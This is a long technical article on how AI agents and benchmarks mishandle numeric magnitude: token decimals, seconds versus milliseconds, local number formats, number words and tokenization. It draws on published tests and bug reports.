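The swap for 153.71 million tokens also contains a magnitude error. The reference minimum is 1537119548300416251509265942. With 18 decimals, that is about 1,537 million tokens, ten times the amount in the request. The two would agree only if the token had 19 decimals, and Zellic's *Eighteen-decimal compliance*, part of a security audit, describes tokens with more than 18 as rare. Gemini 2.5 Flash more likely misplaced the decimal point when it turned the 28-digit number into a request. Pan and colleagues checked some of the requests by hand but evidently did not catch this error.

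In the printed answer for this swap, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 15371 followed by 24 zeros. That is 15,371 million tokens, a hundred times the amount requested and ten times the reference answer. The reference answer was also wrong, so a correct conversion would have failed the comparison too.

Haiku's error would probably have cost the user nothing. The number is the minimum the user will accept for 0.0534 ether, and the exchange cancels the swap if it can't deliver that many tokens. A minimum a hundred times too low would be more dangerous, because the swap would go through even at a terrible price.

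In another printed answer, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, skipped the conversion and wrote 0.015874411512787778 in a field that accepts only whole numbers. The transaction could not have been encoded, so no money could have moved. But if the request had been for 5 tokens, the same omission would have produced a valid value of 5, which is 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ of a token at 18 decimals. Claude Opus 4.5, asked to send 15,107,747.49 SPELL, got the scale right but dropped the 0.49. The strict comparison penalizes that loss of about half a token in 15 million as much as an error by a factor of a thousand.

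### Letting the model write code

*EVM-QuestBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had models write a short program that creates the transaction, rather than the transaction itself, so the program can do the multiplication. The benchmark has 107 tasks on a forked copy of BNB Smart Chain, 62 with a single action and 45 with several steps. For each run, the software picks new random amounts, converts them to the chain's units itself and compares the result with what the model's program did. Transfers must be within 0.1% of the right amount, and approvals must match exactly.

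The best of the 20 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed an average of 35 of the single-action tasks and 41 of the longer ones. In the longer tasks, models could check balances and see the result of each step before continuing, which may be why some did better on them.

Yang and colleagues name unit conversion as one of three common sources of failure, alongside badly encoded calls and missing preliminary steps, but they too give no count. They do report how all 10,700 runs ended:

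| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scored points, no deviation in the amount | 7,013 | 65.5% |
| Scored points, negligible rounding difference | 72 | 0.7% |
| Program failed or had the wrong structure | 1,931 | 18.0% |
| Blockchain rejected the transaction | 493 | 4.6% |
| Other failure | 1,191 | 11.1% |

They conclude that answers were either exactly right or catastrophically wrong, with none off by a few per cent. We would expect this pattern if errors in amounts came mostly from units and decimals, because a misplaced decimal point changes an amount at least tenfold. The pattern isn't strong evidence for that explanation, though, since many of the failures had nothing to do with amounts.

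The table also can't show how many amounts were right. It lists 7,013 runs with no deviation, but the pass counts on the benchmark's leaderboard add up to only about 4,400 runs in which every check succeeded. A program can earn points for calling the right function on the right contract even if it fails another check, so the first row must include about 2,600 runs with at least one failed check. Some of those failures may have been wrong amounts, but Yang and colleagues have not released the individual results, so nobody else can count them.

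They do describe one such failure. The instruction was to transfer 15% of the wallet's balance in BNB, the chain's currency, and some weaker models sent 15 BNB. The transaction succeeded, and only the comparison of amounts revealed the mistake. With B as the balance in BNB, the error factor is

r = 15 / (0.15 × B) = 100 / B

The agent would send a tenth of the right amount from a wallet with 1,000 BNB, and five times the right amount from one with 20 BNB. But the benchmark starts each test account with 100 BNB, where 15% is 15 BNB and r = 1. The check can catch the mistake only if the balance is no longer 100 BNB when the task begins, for instance because account setup used some of it. With a starting balance of 137 BNB, the check would catch the mistake every time.

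## Seconds and milliseconds in timestamps, timeouts and deletion periods

A bare `3600` could mean an hour or 3.6 seconds, because most software counts time in either seconds or milliseconds and both are common. That leaves fewer possibilities than with cryptocurrency, where an agent has to look up how many decimals each token uses.

According to Python's *time* reference page, `time.time()` returns the number of seconds since the start of 1970, and `time.sleep(3600)` pauses a program for an hour. JavaScript uses milliseconds for both timestamps and delays. In MDN, Mozilla's reference for web developers, the *Date.now()* page defines the current time as milliseconds since the start of 1970, and the *Window* page gives the delay for the timer `setTimeout` in milliseconds.

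Redis, a database that many programs use for temporary data, has two commands that set how long to wait before deleting an entry. *EXPIRE* takes the time in seconds, and *PEXPIRE* takes it in milliseconds. Apache Kafka, a system that stores streams of records such as orders or log entries, has a setting for how long to keep them. Its *Topic Configs* page lists the setting as `retention.ms`, in milliseconds.

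| Setting | Unit | One hour | Result if the agent uses the other unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python `time.sleep` | seconds | 3600 | waits almost 42 days |
| Redis `EXPIRE` | seconds | 3600 | keeps the entry almost 42 days |
| Redis `PEXPIRE` | milliseconds | 3600000 | deletes the entry after 3.6 seconds |
| JavaScript `setTimeout` | milliseconds | 3600000 | waits 3.6 seconds |
| Kafka `retention.ms` | milliseconds | 3600000 | keeps records 3.6 seconds |

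If the Redis entry is a login session, the mistake in the second row keeps a user logged in for six weeks instead of an hour. Redis accepts the command and returns 1, as it would for the correct number. Its `TTL` command returns the time remaining in seconds, so an agent that checked afterwards would see 3600000 where it expected 3600.

A delay that is too large can make JavaScript's `setTimeout` fire too early. The maximum is 2,147,483,647 milliseconds, about 24.8 days, and in Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, a timer with a longer delay fires immediately. If an agent writes a script that should wait an hour but converts to milliseconds twice, the delay becomes 3,600,000,000 instead of 3,600,000, and the script doesn't wait at all. A delay of thirty days exceeds the maximum even when the agent converts it correctly, so a script meant to delete an account in thirty days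 would delete it at once. Spelling out the unit doesn't help, because JavaScript turns the text "1 second" into a delay of 0.

### A week of records cut to ten minutes

Suppose a user asks an agent to keep a week of records in a Kafka topic, which is a named stream. A week has 7 × 24 × 60 × 60 = 604,800 seconds, and the agent writes 604800 into `retention.ms`. Kafka reads this as 604.8 seconds, or about ten minutes:

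r = 604,800 milliseconds / 604,800 seconds = 0.001

Under Kafka's default policy, everything older than ten minutes is now eligible for deletion. Kafka deletes whole files, so some older records may survive for a while if they share a file with newer ones. But the setting also makes Kafka close the file it is writing once the time limit applies, so even a topic with little traffic can soon lose its old records. After marking a file for deletion, Kafka waits one minute by default before removing it from disk, which leaves little time to notice the mistake.

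Kafka's default retention is already seven days, written as 604800000 milliseconds. If nobody had changed it, the agent could have met the request by doing nothing. Reading the existing value first would have shown the agent the right scale, but the command Apache Kafka gives for inspecting a topic lists only overridden settings, so it wouldn't show the value on a topic that uses the default.

A value that is too small destroys data here, because the setting controls how long records are kept. The opposite mistake, a value of 604800000000 milliseconds, would keep the records for 7,000 days, or about 19 years. That could fill the disks and might break a promise to delete personal data, but no data is lost and somebody can correct the setting later.

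Kafka accepts any value from −1 upwards, where −1 means no time limit. A higher minimum would catch this mistake, but it would also reject valid settings, since ten minutes is a reasonable period for a busy stream of temporary data and a range check works only if correct and mistaken values don't overlap.

### Why a wrong timestamp is easier to spot than a wrong duration

A timestamp gives a moment as the time elapsed since the start of 1970 in Coordinated Universal Time. The table shows the same moment written in both units, and what happens if software assumes the wrong one:

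| Number | Read as seconds | Read as milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1764335997 | 28 November 2025, 13:19:57 | 21 January 1970, 10:05:35 |
| 1764335997000 | around the year 57,880 | 28 November 2025, 13:19:57 |

Timestamps for dates between September 2001 and November 2286 have 10 digits in seconds and 13 in milliseconds, so a program can usually identify the unit by counting digits. A 10-digit number read as milliseconds always falls between January and April 1970, and an agent booking a meeting has no reason to choose a date in that period. The rule is less useful for birth dates, because 1764335997 is a valid timestamp in milliseconds for somebody born on 21 January 1970.

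Durations have no such pattern. A value of 3600 could be an hour in seconds or a sensible web request timeout in milliseconds, and 30000 could be thirty seconds or a little over eight hours. You need to know what the duration is for to tell which unit is right.

Even an obviously wrong timestamp does damage if the tool acts on it without checking. The Redis command *PEXPIREAT* deletes an entry at a given time, specified in milliseconds. If an agent wants to keep an entry until next month but supplies the time in seconds, the date falls in January 1970. Redis then deletes the entry immediately because that date is in the past.

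By default, Kafka rejects records dated more than an hour ahead of the server's clock but accepts records up to 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 milliseconds old, or about 292 million years. If a program stamps its records in seconds instead of milliseconds, Kafka therefore accepts them as records from January 1970. Kafka also uses these timestamps to calculate records' ages, so a file containing only such records is eligible for deletion as soon as it closes, even if the retention period is set correctly. Similarly, Python's `localtime` function may raise an error for the year 57,880, because many systems support dates only up to 2038, but it accepts January 1970.

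For timestamps, the difference between the intended date and the written one is more informative than their ratio, the error factor r. If an agent sets a reminder for ten minutes from now but writes the timestamp in seconds instead of milliseconds, r is 0.001 when measured from 1970. But the user cares about the wait, and the reminder is dated almost 56 years in the past.

Agents also get timestamps wrong for reasons unrelated to units. In a proposed change to an agent's scheduling tool, the developer Devansh-bit writes that language models "reliably miscalculate" times in milliseconds since 1970, so jobs are scheduled in the past and never run. Devansh-bit blames the models' training data, which leaves them with an outdated idea of the current date. The proposal includes no examples of the wrong values, so some could have been unit errors. Counting digits can reveal a unit error, but it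 wouldn't catch a millisecond timestamp that is a year out, because it still has 13 digits.

Devansh-bit's solution is to let the model give a delay in milliseconds, such as 600000 for ten minutes, which the server adds to the current time on its own clock. The model no longer needs to know the date, but a unit error is harder to see in a duration. The tool also accepts the delay under the names `delay` and `in`, neither of which includes the unit, and an agent that enters 600 there for ten minutes will get 0.6 seconds.

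OpenClaw, the framework behind Lobstar Wilde, replaced the field `atMs` with `at` in versions from early 2026, according to *cron mastery*, a guide to scheduling OpenClaw tasks. The new field takes a written date such as "2026-02-06T01:30:00Z". A written date seems better for an appointment because it can't be off by a factor of a thousand, though the agent still has to know today's date.

### Mix-ups in the software around agents

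There is no well-attested public case from 2025 or 2026 in which an agent lost data or caused other serious harm by confusing seconds with milliseconds. The closest reports describe bugs in the programs that run agents, and don't establish that a model wrote the faulty code.

*Local shell commands on Windows can time out immediately*, a 2026 bug report by ni chun about the desktop agent app Alma, describes how even `echo hello`, which only prints a word, timed out. The app seems to have passed a timeout of 10, meant as seconds, to JavaScript's `setTimeout`, which takes milliseconds, so the command had only 10 milliseconds to run. Multiplying the value by 1,000 fixed the problem. If this diagnosis is right, the model's number was correct and the app used the wrong unit. The error was easy to notice because almost nothing worked.

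A timeout that is too long is harder to notice. The developers of code-review-graph, an add-on for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, found that its installer wrote timeouts of 5000 and 3000 for hooks, commands that run automatically at set points in the agent's work. These values were intended as milliseconds, but Claude Code reads them as seconds, so a hook meant to stop after five seconds could have run for 83 minutes. This probably never happened, because the same settings file had a structural mistake that made Claude Code reject it. The developers fixed both mistakes together. If they had fixed only the structure, Claude Code would have accepted the file with the wrong timeouts.

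This mistake is easy to make because Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has a very similar feature with a field also called `timeout`, but its *Hooks reference* gives the unit as milliseconds. The default is 60000. A person or agent who copied that number into Claude Code, where the unit is seconds, would set a limit of 16 hours and 40 minutes. OpenClaw uses both units in one product and converts between them, but its settings include the unit in their names, `timeoutMs` and `timeoutSeconds`.

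The command-running tool in OpenAI's coding agent Codex used to call its time limit argument `timeout`, without giving the unit. In one version, the schema gave the model no description of the argument. A comment in the code gave the unit as seconds, although the tool counted milliseconds. Dylan (2025), in *Small updates to ensure shell consistency*, renamed the argument `timeout_ms`, corrected the comment and added a description for the model. The old name still works, so a model that writes `"timeout": 10` for ten seconds will get ten milliseconds. Dylan wanted to make the tool clearer to the model but mentions no particular failure, so the change shows that the developers saw a risk, but not that Codex had been getting timeouts wrong.

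### When the unit changes halfway through a calculation

An agent often receives a time in one unit and needs it in another, for example when a tool returns seconds and the user asked for minutes. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested a similar situation without tools. It gave each model questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, along with the first steps of each solution. The model had to finish each solution twice, once from the original steps and once from altered ones.

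Aravindan and Kejriwal tested 13 models on five alterations, using 100 problems for each. One alteration changed the unit of an intermediate result, for example from 240 minutes to 14,400 seconds or from dollars to cents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote these changes and was instructed to keep the mathematics valid. The table shows the share of correct answers for six of the models and the average for all 13.

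| Model | Original steps | Changed unit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 98% |
| Mistral Large | 97% | 96% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 85% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97% | 77% |
| Ministral 3B | 83% | 50% |
| Average of all 13 | 94.8% | 86.2% |

The average drop was about 9 percentage points, but it would be about 5 without Ministral 3B and GPT-4o mini. These are the only two models whose individual drops Aravindan and Kejriwal mark as statistically significant, and GPT-4o mini's is significant only at the 90% level. Still, all 13 models did worse with the changed unit, so the effect is probably real.

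Larger model size helped less with units than with arithmetic. When Aravindan and Kejriwal inserted a wrong sum instead of a changed unit, Ministral 3B dropped by 58 points and the much larger GPT-5.2 by only 7. With a changed unit, GPT-5.2 dropped by 8 points, at least as much as with the wrong sum.

In one printed example, a girl has three hours for her homework and a project, and the altered solution gave this as 10,800 seconds instead of 180 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the 10,800 seconds incorrect, although it equals three hours. The model went back to 180 minutes, which matched the unit used for the other times in the problem, then subtracted 150 minutes of homework and correctly answered 30.

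The other problem asked how many minutes a man needs to wash 64 windows. The altered solution gave the time as 9,600 seconds. GPT-4o mini worked out the correct answer, 160 minutes, but then converted it to seconds and answered 9600. If it had entered that number in a tool argument measured in minutes, the duration would have been six days and 16 hours, 60 times too long.

The 9-point drop probably overstates how often the models lost track of a quantity. Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that many of the questions don't specify a unit. If a question asks only "How long will it take?", an answer in seconds can be right even though the scoring counts it as wrong. A tool would be just as strict as the scoring, but a good tool schema specifies the unit.

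## Decimal commas, thousands separators and other local number formats

A number can change size even when everyone agrees on the unit. Americans write 922,436.38 where Germans write 922.436,38, so each country groups digits with the mark that the other uses for decimals. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, tested language models on six such formats. They also sampled documents from four large text collections of the kind used to train models, and counted the numbers that fitted only one format:

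| Format | Where it is common | Share of numbers in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 922,436.38 | United States, United Kingdom | 63% |
| 922 436,38 | France | 10% |
| 9,22,436.38 | India, Bangladesh | 10% |
| 922 436.38 | some scientific writing | 8% |
| 922.436,38 | Germany, Italy, Brazil | 7% |
| 922'436,38 | Switzerland | 2% |

Models have therefore probably seen the American format about ten times as often as the German one.

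### One mark followed by three digits

The number 1.234,56 can be read only one way. It contains both a period and a comma, and the decimal marker always comes last, so the comma is the decimal marker and the value is a little over twelve hundred. The periods in 1.234.567 must be thousands separators, because a number can't have two decimal markers. The comma in 42,56 must be a decimal marker, because a thousands separator would have three digits after it, even in Indian grouping.

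The ambiguous numbers have a single separator, with one to three digits before it and exactly three after it. An American reads 1.234 as a little over one, while a German reads it as over twelve hundred, and the readings are reversed for 1,234. A wrong guess makes the value 1,000 times too large or too small.

Context often shows which number format is in use. "1.500 Euro" usually means fifteen hundred euros, because prices in euros normally have two decimals, although German petrol stations give the price per litre to three. Kuwaiti dinars have three decimals, so "1.500 dinars" could mean one and a half dinars or fifteen hundred. Weights are also ambiguous, since "1,250 kg" on an invoice could mean 1.25 kilograms or 1.25 tonnes. Another number in the same document may help. For example, an invoice that contains 922.436,38 uses decimal commas.

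The language of a message is weaker evidence of its number format. Spanish speakers usually write a decimal point in Mexico and a decimal comma in Spain, and a German who writes in English may use either format.

### What software does with the separators

JSON numbers can contain a decimal point but not a decimal comma or thousands separators, so an agent has to convert a German customer's number before writing it as a numeric argument. If the agent copies "3,5" unchanged, `{"amount": 3,5}` is invalid JSON and causes an error. If it copies "1.500", the German format for fifteen hundred, `{"amount": 1.500}` is valid and is read as one and a half, without an error.

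If a tool takes amounts as text, an agent can copy a German customer's number exactly and the amount can still be wrong. A schema that requires only a string accepts "1.234,56", and the amount then depends on the code that converts the string to a number.

JavaScript's `parseFloat` reads as far as it can and ignores the rest. It stops at the comma in "1.234,56" and returns 1.234. Another common method is to delete all commas first, which works for American and Indian numbers but not for decimal commas:

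| Text | Intended number | `parseFloat` | Delete commas, then parse |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1,234.56" | 1,234.56 | 1 | 1234.56 |
| "9,22,436.38" | 922,436.38 | 9 | 922436.38 |
| "1.234,56" | 1,234.56 | 1.234 | 1.23456 |
| "3,5" | 3.5 | 3 | 35 |
| "42,56" | 42.56 | 42 | 4256 |

Neither method reports an error for any of these. Python's `float` rejects all five, so the agent can correct the number. But no parser can reject "1.234", because it is a valid number in both conventions.

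In the last row of the table, 4256 is the right value for €42,56 if the tool counts cents, so a developer who tests with that price may conclude that the code handles German amounts. The same code would turn "42,5" into 425, which is €4.25 instead of €42.50.

### Answer checkers that can't read the answers

The same parsing faults affect tests of language models, because a program usually extracts the number from each answer and compares it with the right one. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google, examines a widely used checker for MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems translated into ten languages. The checker deletes commas, takes the last number it finds and drops any zeros at the end of the decimals. A correct French answer of "2.000", meaning two thousand, becomes 2. Writing it as "2 000" doesn't help, because the last number is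 then 000.

With this checker, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Fixing the checker to read French number formats correctly raised the French score by 10 percentage points, so the checker's misreadings accounted for more than half of the apparent weakness in French. Correcting faulty questions, many of them mistranslated, added another 8.4 points. The final scores were 98.4% in French and 99.6% in English.

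Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found a similar fault in their own work, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They had trained several open models to reason in Greek, which uses the same separators as German, but their checker deleted commas before parsing. On the mathematics questions, one model gave six answers with a Greek thousands separator, and the checker marked five correct ones wrong. For instance, it read 114.200 as 114.2. The checker could also accept a wrong answer by accident, because it turned "3,5" into 35. Only 5 of 1,100 answers (0.45%) were affected, so none of the paper's conclusions changed.

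They found the fault while reviewing the checker for use as a reward in reinforcement learning, where it could have done more harm. In their training method, the model answers each question eight times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the average of the eight. Suppose all eight answers are correct, but four use the Greek format, "114.200", and four the English format, "114,200". The faulty checker gives the Greek-format answers 0 and the others 1. The average is 0.5, so training would reinforce the English format, and the model would learn to write "114,200" to Greek users, who would read it as 114.2.

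Before starting this training, Kirouane and Petrocheilos replaced the parser with one that reads Greek numbers. They also tested the reward against 28 ways a model might exploit it, one of which used number formats. They point out that researchers can correct a faulty analysis and run it again, whereas a faulty reward changes the model itself.

A checker can avoid the fault by choosing separators based on the language. The checker in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) treats the comma as the decimal marker in nine languages, including German, French and Portuguese, and the point as the decimal marker in the others. This works well for a test where each question's language is known. A tool for customers would also need the user's country, since a German speaker in Zurich may well write 922'436.

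### How well models read and write the formats

Reddy and colleagues wrote 336 sums in each of the six formats and had nine models answer them without showing any working. Of the four large models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did nearly as well as with plain digits when they could answer in any format. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not, which may be partly because of how it splits digits into tokens.

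The differences grew when the answer had to be in the same format as the question. Accuracy was highest with the American format and lowest with the German one, which swaps the comma and the point. Reddy and colleagues suggest that models have mostly seen digits grouped by points in internet addresses such as 192.168.100.200, which are not used in arithmetic.

To separate the effect of the format from other influences, they fitted a logistic regression. It estimates how each factor changes the odds of a correct answer, meaning the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. A coefficient β multiplies the odds by e^β. The last column below shows what this would mean for a model that gets 90% right in the American format:

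| Format | β | Odds multiplied by | Accuracy, if 90% in the American format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 922.436,38 | −2.259 | 0.10 | 48% |
| 922 436,38 | −1.460 | 0.23 | 68% |
| 9,22,436.38 | −1.342 | 0.26 | 70% |
| 922'436,38 | −1.278 | 0.28 | 71% |
| 922 436.38 | −0.991 | 0.37 | 77% |

These figures don't show how often a model would send the wrong amount of money, because an answer with the right value in the wrong format counted as an error. An agent that writes a JSON number only needs the right value.

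The test also can't measure how often the models misread a separator. One sample sum is 922.436,38 + 4.359, where the second number is over four thousand. The correct total is 926,795.38. A model that reads 4.359 as a decimal gets 922,440.739, which is only 0.5% too low even though it misread one input by a factor of a thousand. Reddy and colleagues would have counted this as an arithmetic error. They conclude that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o understood the German format but sometimes miscalculated, because the models made many arithmetic errors in it. Some of those errors may have been misreadings.

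They also tried two ways of helping the models. One named the decimal marker and the grouping separator in the prompt. The other gave two worked examples, such as 4 958,155 multiplied by 93,2, with the answer 462 100,046. Relative to the version that accepted any format, the odds of a correct answer changed as follows:

| Prompt | β | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the same format | −0.793 | 0.45 |
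| The same, with the separators named | −0.075 | 0.93 |
| The same, with two worked examples | 1.694 | 5.4 |

Reddy and colleagues conclude that naming the separators brought no noticeable improvement, although by their coefficients the odds of a correct answer were about twice as high with the separators named. The two examples raised the odds twelvefold, so they were clearly the better method. A developer who knows that a tool will receive German amounts could put two converted amounts in its description, though nobody has shown that the gain carries over from arithmetic problems to tool calls.

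Translation is closer to what an agent does, because the quantity stays the same and only the format changes. In *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, Kaye (2026) had five small models translate sentences between English and German. The sentences contained numbers and came from European Parliament debates, medical documents and news commentary. Kaye scored each number out of two, with one point for the right value and one for the right format. The table shows the share of points lost when the prompt only asked for a translation and when it also gave the rules for separators.

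| Model | English to German | With rules | German to English | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.8% | 8.3% | 12.1% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 19.7% | 17.2% | 16.7% | 14.7% |
| TowerInstruct-7B | 26.0% | 32.2% | 33.5% | 38.2% |
| SalamandraTA-7B | 56.9% | 53.2% | 69.6% | 68.8% |
| SalamandraTA-2B | 78.0% | 69.0% | 63.5% | 57.4% |

The three models that scored lowest did so despite specialising in translation. The Salamandra models often rewrote values in words, which earned no points even when the value was right, so their error rates are a poor measure of how often they got quantities wrong. The scoring is also too lenient. If a model leaves the English "123,456" unchanged in a German sentence, it would probably still earn the point for format, because 123,456 is a well-formed German number. A German reader would take it to be a number a thousand times too small.

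Kaye recommends putting the rules in the prompt, because this gave the best average score across times, dates and numbers. For numbers alone, the average gain was less than two percentage points, and two of the five models did worse. Specifying the locale, as in "German (de_DE)", barely changed the average for numbers. Asking for a step-by-step translation cut Qwen3-4B's English-to-German score from 92% to 52%.

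All of these models are small or have since been superseded. The corrected MGSM scores suggest that stronger models handle numbers in ordinary text well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 99.6% of the problems in German and all of them in French, and GPT-5 scored almost as high. However, the story in these problems often makes it obvious whether a number is in the thousands.

Two tests from September 2026 cover newer models working as agents. In one of them, *WorldBench*, Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, office tasks written separately for each language. They inspected 400 failures and found that the agent had followed the wrong country's conventions in 21.4% of the non-English ones and 6.8% of the English ones. In one French task, the agent has to email a mileage allowance of 112 × €0.38, and it fails if it writes 42.56 instead of 42,56. No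 reader would mistake that amount, so this would be a style error that leaves the value unchanged (an error factor of 1).

The category also includes dates in the wrong order, and its share was highest in Chinese, at 26.9%. Chinese uses the comma and the point as English does, so decimal commas can't explain that result. They may account for only a small part of the failures in the other languages.

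*BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and three other recent models in 23 languages. Only 3–5% of the failures it classified were explicitly language-related, and most of those involved misusing a tool, for instance by passing arguments in the wrong language. But the classified failures came from tasks in English, Chinese, Thai and Tamil, none of which uses a decimal comma.

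Neither test measures how often a current agent reads "1.500" as one and a half. The mistake is probably rare when the whole message is in German. It seems more likely when the number arrives without context, for example in a spreadsheet column that an English-speaking colleague forwarded.

### Other digits and other counting words

Some languages have their own digits as well. Reddy and colleagues also tested 20 other sets of numerals, such as the Devanagari १७२९ for 1729. On average, the four large models correctly converted 77–92% of these numbers into standard digits. Their accuracy on arithmetic was 66–87% lower than with standard digits. Listing the digit equivalents in the prompt helped most. For a tool call, a program can convert the digits reliably because each has exactly one standard counterpart.

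Words for large numbers are harder to convert because languages group digits differently. English has a new word for every three digits (thousand, million, billion). Chinese has one for every four, so 万 is 10,000 and 亿 is 100,000,000. In India, a lakh is 100,000 and a crore is 10,000,000. Indian commas follow these units, so 9,22,436 is nine lakh, twenty-two thousand, four hundred and thirty-six. A familiar word can also mislead, since the German "Billion" is a trillion in English.

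For example, 三百八十二万六千九百九十五 is 382 万 and 6,995:

382 × 10,000 + 6,995 = 3,826,995

A model that reads 万 (ten thousand) as a thousand turns 382万6995 (3,826,995) into 388,995. The result is about 0.1016 times the correct value, not exactly 0.1, because only the part before 万 shrinks. A check for errors of exactly a factor of ten would therefore miss it.

*NUMCoT* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested how well seven models of an earlier generation could turn 400 written-out numbers of up to a trillion into digits. ChatGPT converted all of them correctly from English but only 61% from Chinese. ChatGLM-Turbo, from a Chinese company, did better in Chinese (81%) than in English (61%), so the difficulty of the conversion probably depends more on the training data than on the language. Most errors were in magnitude, such as reading six hundred million as six billion.

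ChatGPT did worse on these conversions when asked to think step by step, getting 46% right in Chinese and 68% in English. Xu and colleagues suggest that longer answers gave the model more room for mistakes. But the same instruction raised its English score on conversions between units, such as grams and milligrams, from 48% to 77%.

More recent models vary widely. Reddy and colleagues included 30 Chinese numbers in their conversion test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 100% of them right, GPT-4o 80%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37% and Llama 3.3 20%.

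## Long numbers and exponents: how models read digits and how software rewrites them

Even a number without a unit or separators can cause trouble, because a language model doesn't see it as a row of digits. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into text tokens, the chunks of characters that the model reads and writes as single symbols. Developers cut numbers in different ways. This is what happens to 52439283, the number of LOBSTAR that Lobstar Wilde gave away:

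| Method | Text tokens | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 5-2-4-3-9-2-8-3 | Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen, Gemini 2.5 |
| Threes from the left | 524-392-83 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 |
| Threes from the right | 52-439-283 | Arcee Trinity Large |

Of the eight leading models tested in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), most used longer chunks, though the two Gemini 2.5 models used single digits. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives the reason for splitting from the right, which is that every chunk then has a fixed place value:

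52439283 = 52 × 1,000,000 + 439 × 1,000 + 283

52439283 = 524 × 100,000 + 392 × 100 + 83

The multipliers in the first line are the same powers of a thousand for every number, while those in the second line depend on how long the number is. With one more digit, as in 524392831, the text token 524 would stand for 524 million instead of 52.4 million. With one digit fewer, it would stand for 5.24 million.

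### Sums that fail at the fourth digit

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, measured how much the direction in which a model splits digits matters. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 add numbers of seven to nine digits after showing them eight worked examples. Both models split plain numbers from the left, but commas change this because no text token in these models contains both digits and a comma. The number 8,302,080 therefore has to split into 8, 302 and 080.

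| Model (March 2023 version) | Plain digits | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 | 84.4% | 98.9% |

Singh and Strouse also tried spaces, points, dollar signs and hash signs, in case commas had helped only because they are common in ordinary text. These separators worked about as well. Separators that grouped the digits from the left didn't help, so the gain didn't come from the extra tokens alone.

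GPT-3.5 did worst when the sum had more digits than either of the numbers it was adding:

| | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 830-208-0 | 352-945-6 | 118-315-36 |
| From the right | 8-302-080 | 3-529-456 | 11-831-536 |

In the first row, 830 and 352 stand for ten thousands, but 118 stands for hundred thousands, so the chunks no longer line up. GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of such sums right. When it was wrong, the first three digits were always correct and the fourth was always wrong.

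A sum with a wrong fourth digit is still off by less than 1% if it has the right length and its first three digits are correct. GPT-3.5 gave a sum of the wrong length or no valid answer in only 0.5% of these 400 problems, so at most two sums could have been off by a factor of ten or so. Splitting from the left therefore explains wrong account balances better than it explains hundredfold refunds.

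When GPT-3.5 rewrote a problem without commas to include them before solving it, it did nearly as well as when the question already had commas. The gap between the two directions was much smaller in GPT-4's June 2023 version, but it grew again in GPT-4 Turbo.

### Reading digits and writing them

Adding commas to a number changes both its text and how it splits into tokens. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the split alone by keeping the text the same and moving only the token boundaries. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 1,000 addition and subtraction problems with ten-digit numbers. It solved 36.5% with its usual split from the left and 70.2% with a split from the right, although it had not been trained on the new split.

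*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) argues that how a model writes numbers matters more than how it reads them. A model that writes 578 as one text token has to predict all three digits in a single step. If it writes each digit as a separate token, it can predict them one at a time, and the training signal identifies which digit was wrong.

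They tested this on very small models that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some read and wrote single digits, some read and wrote whole numbers, and others read one way and wrote the other. The models that wrote single digits learned faster and more reliably, however they read the question. But how a model read the question seems to have mattered too. Among models that wrote whole numbers, the best versions that read single digits got 98.9% of sums right, and the best that read whole numbers got 85.3%. Zheng and colleagues also nearly doubled Llama's accuracy by changing only how it read the question.

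An agent has to write a number to put it in a tool call. If Baeumel and colleagues are right, two models with different tokenizers could differ in how reliably they fill in an amount, even if they understand the request equally well. Published comparisons seldom account for tokenization. Of 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning that the group checked, only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers.

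Newer models still seem to benefit from commas in some cases. Some of the models Reddy and colleagues tested matched or beat their plain-digit scores with American-style commas. Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor results with separators are consistent with its tokenizer, which reads digits one at a time, so commas can't improve how they are grouped. An agent can't put commas in a JSON number, but it could first write the amount with commas in its reasoning. Nobody has tested whether that makes tool calls more accurate.

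*Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) is sometimes relevant here, but it mostly tests GPT-4o mini on counting letters and sorting or reversing strings, and it includes no arithmetic with long numbers. The only task with digits was sorting them. The model sorted 5 to 10 digits correctly 56.2% of the time when they formed an unbroken string and 84.4% of the time when they were separate items in a list. With 15 to 20 digits, it almost always failed in both formats.

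### How accuracy falls with length

*Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a much broader test. It pairs 17 kinds of task, such as adding two numbers, picking the larger one, finding a particular digit and counting the digits, with whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation, where 1.5e3 means 1,500. Excluding pairings that make no sense or are too complex leaves 41. The models had to answer directly, without tools or written working.

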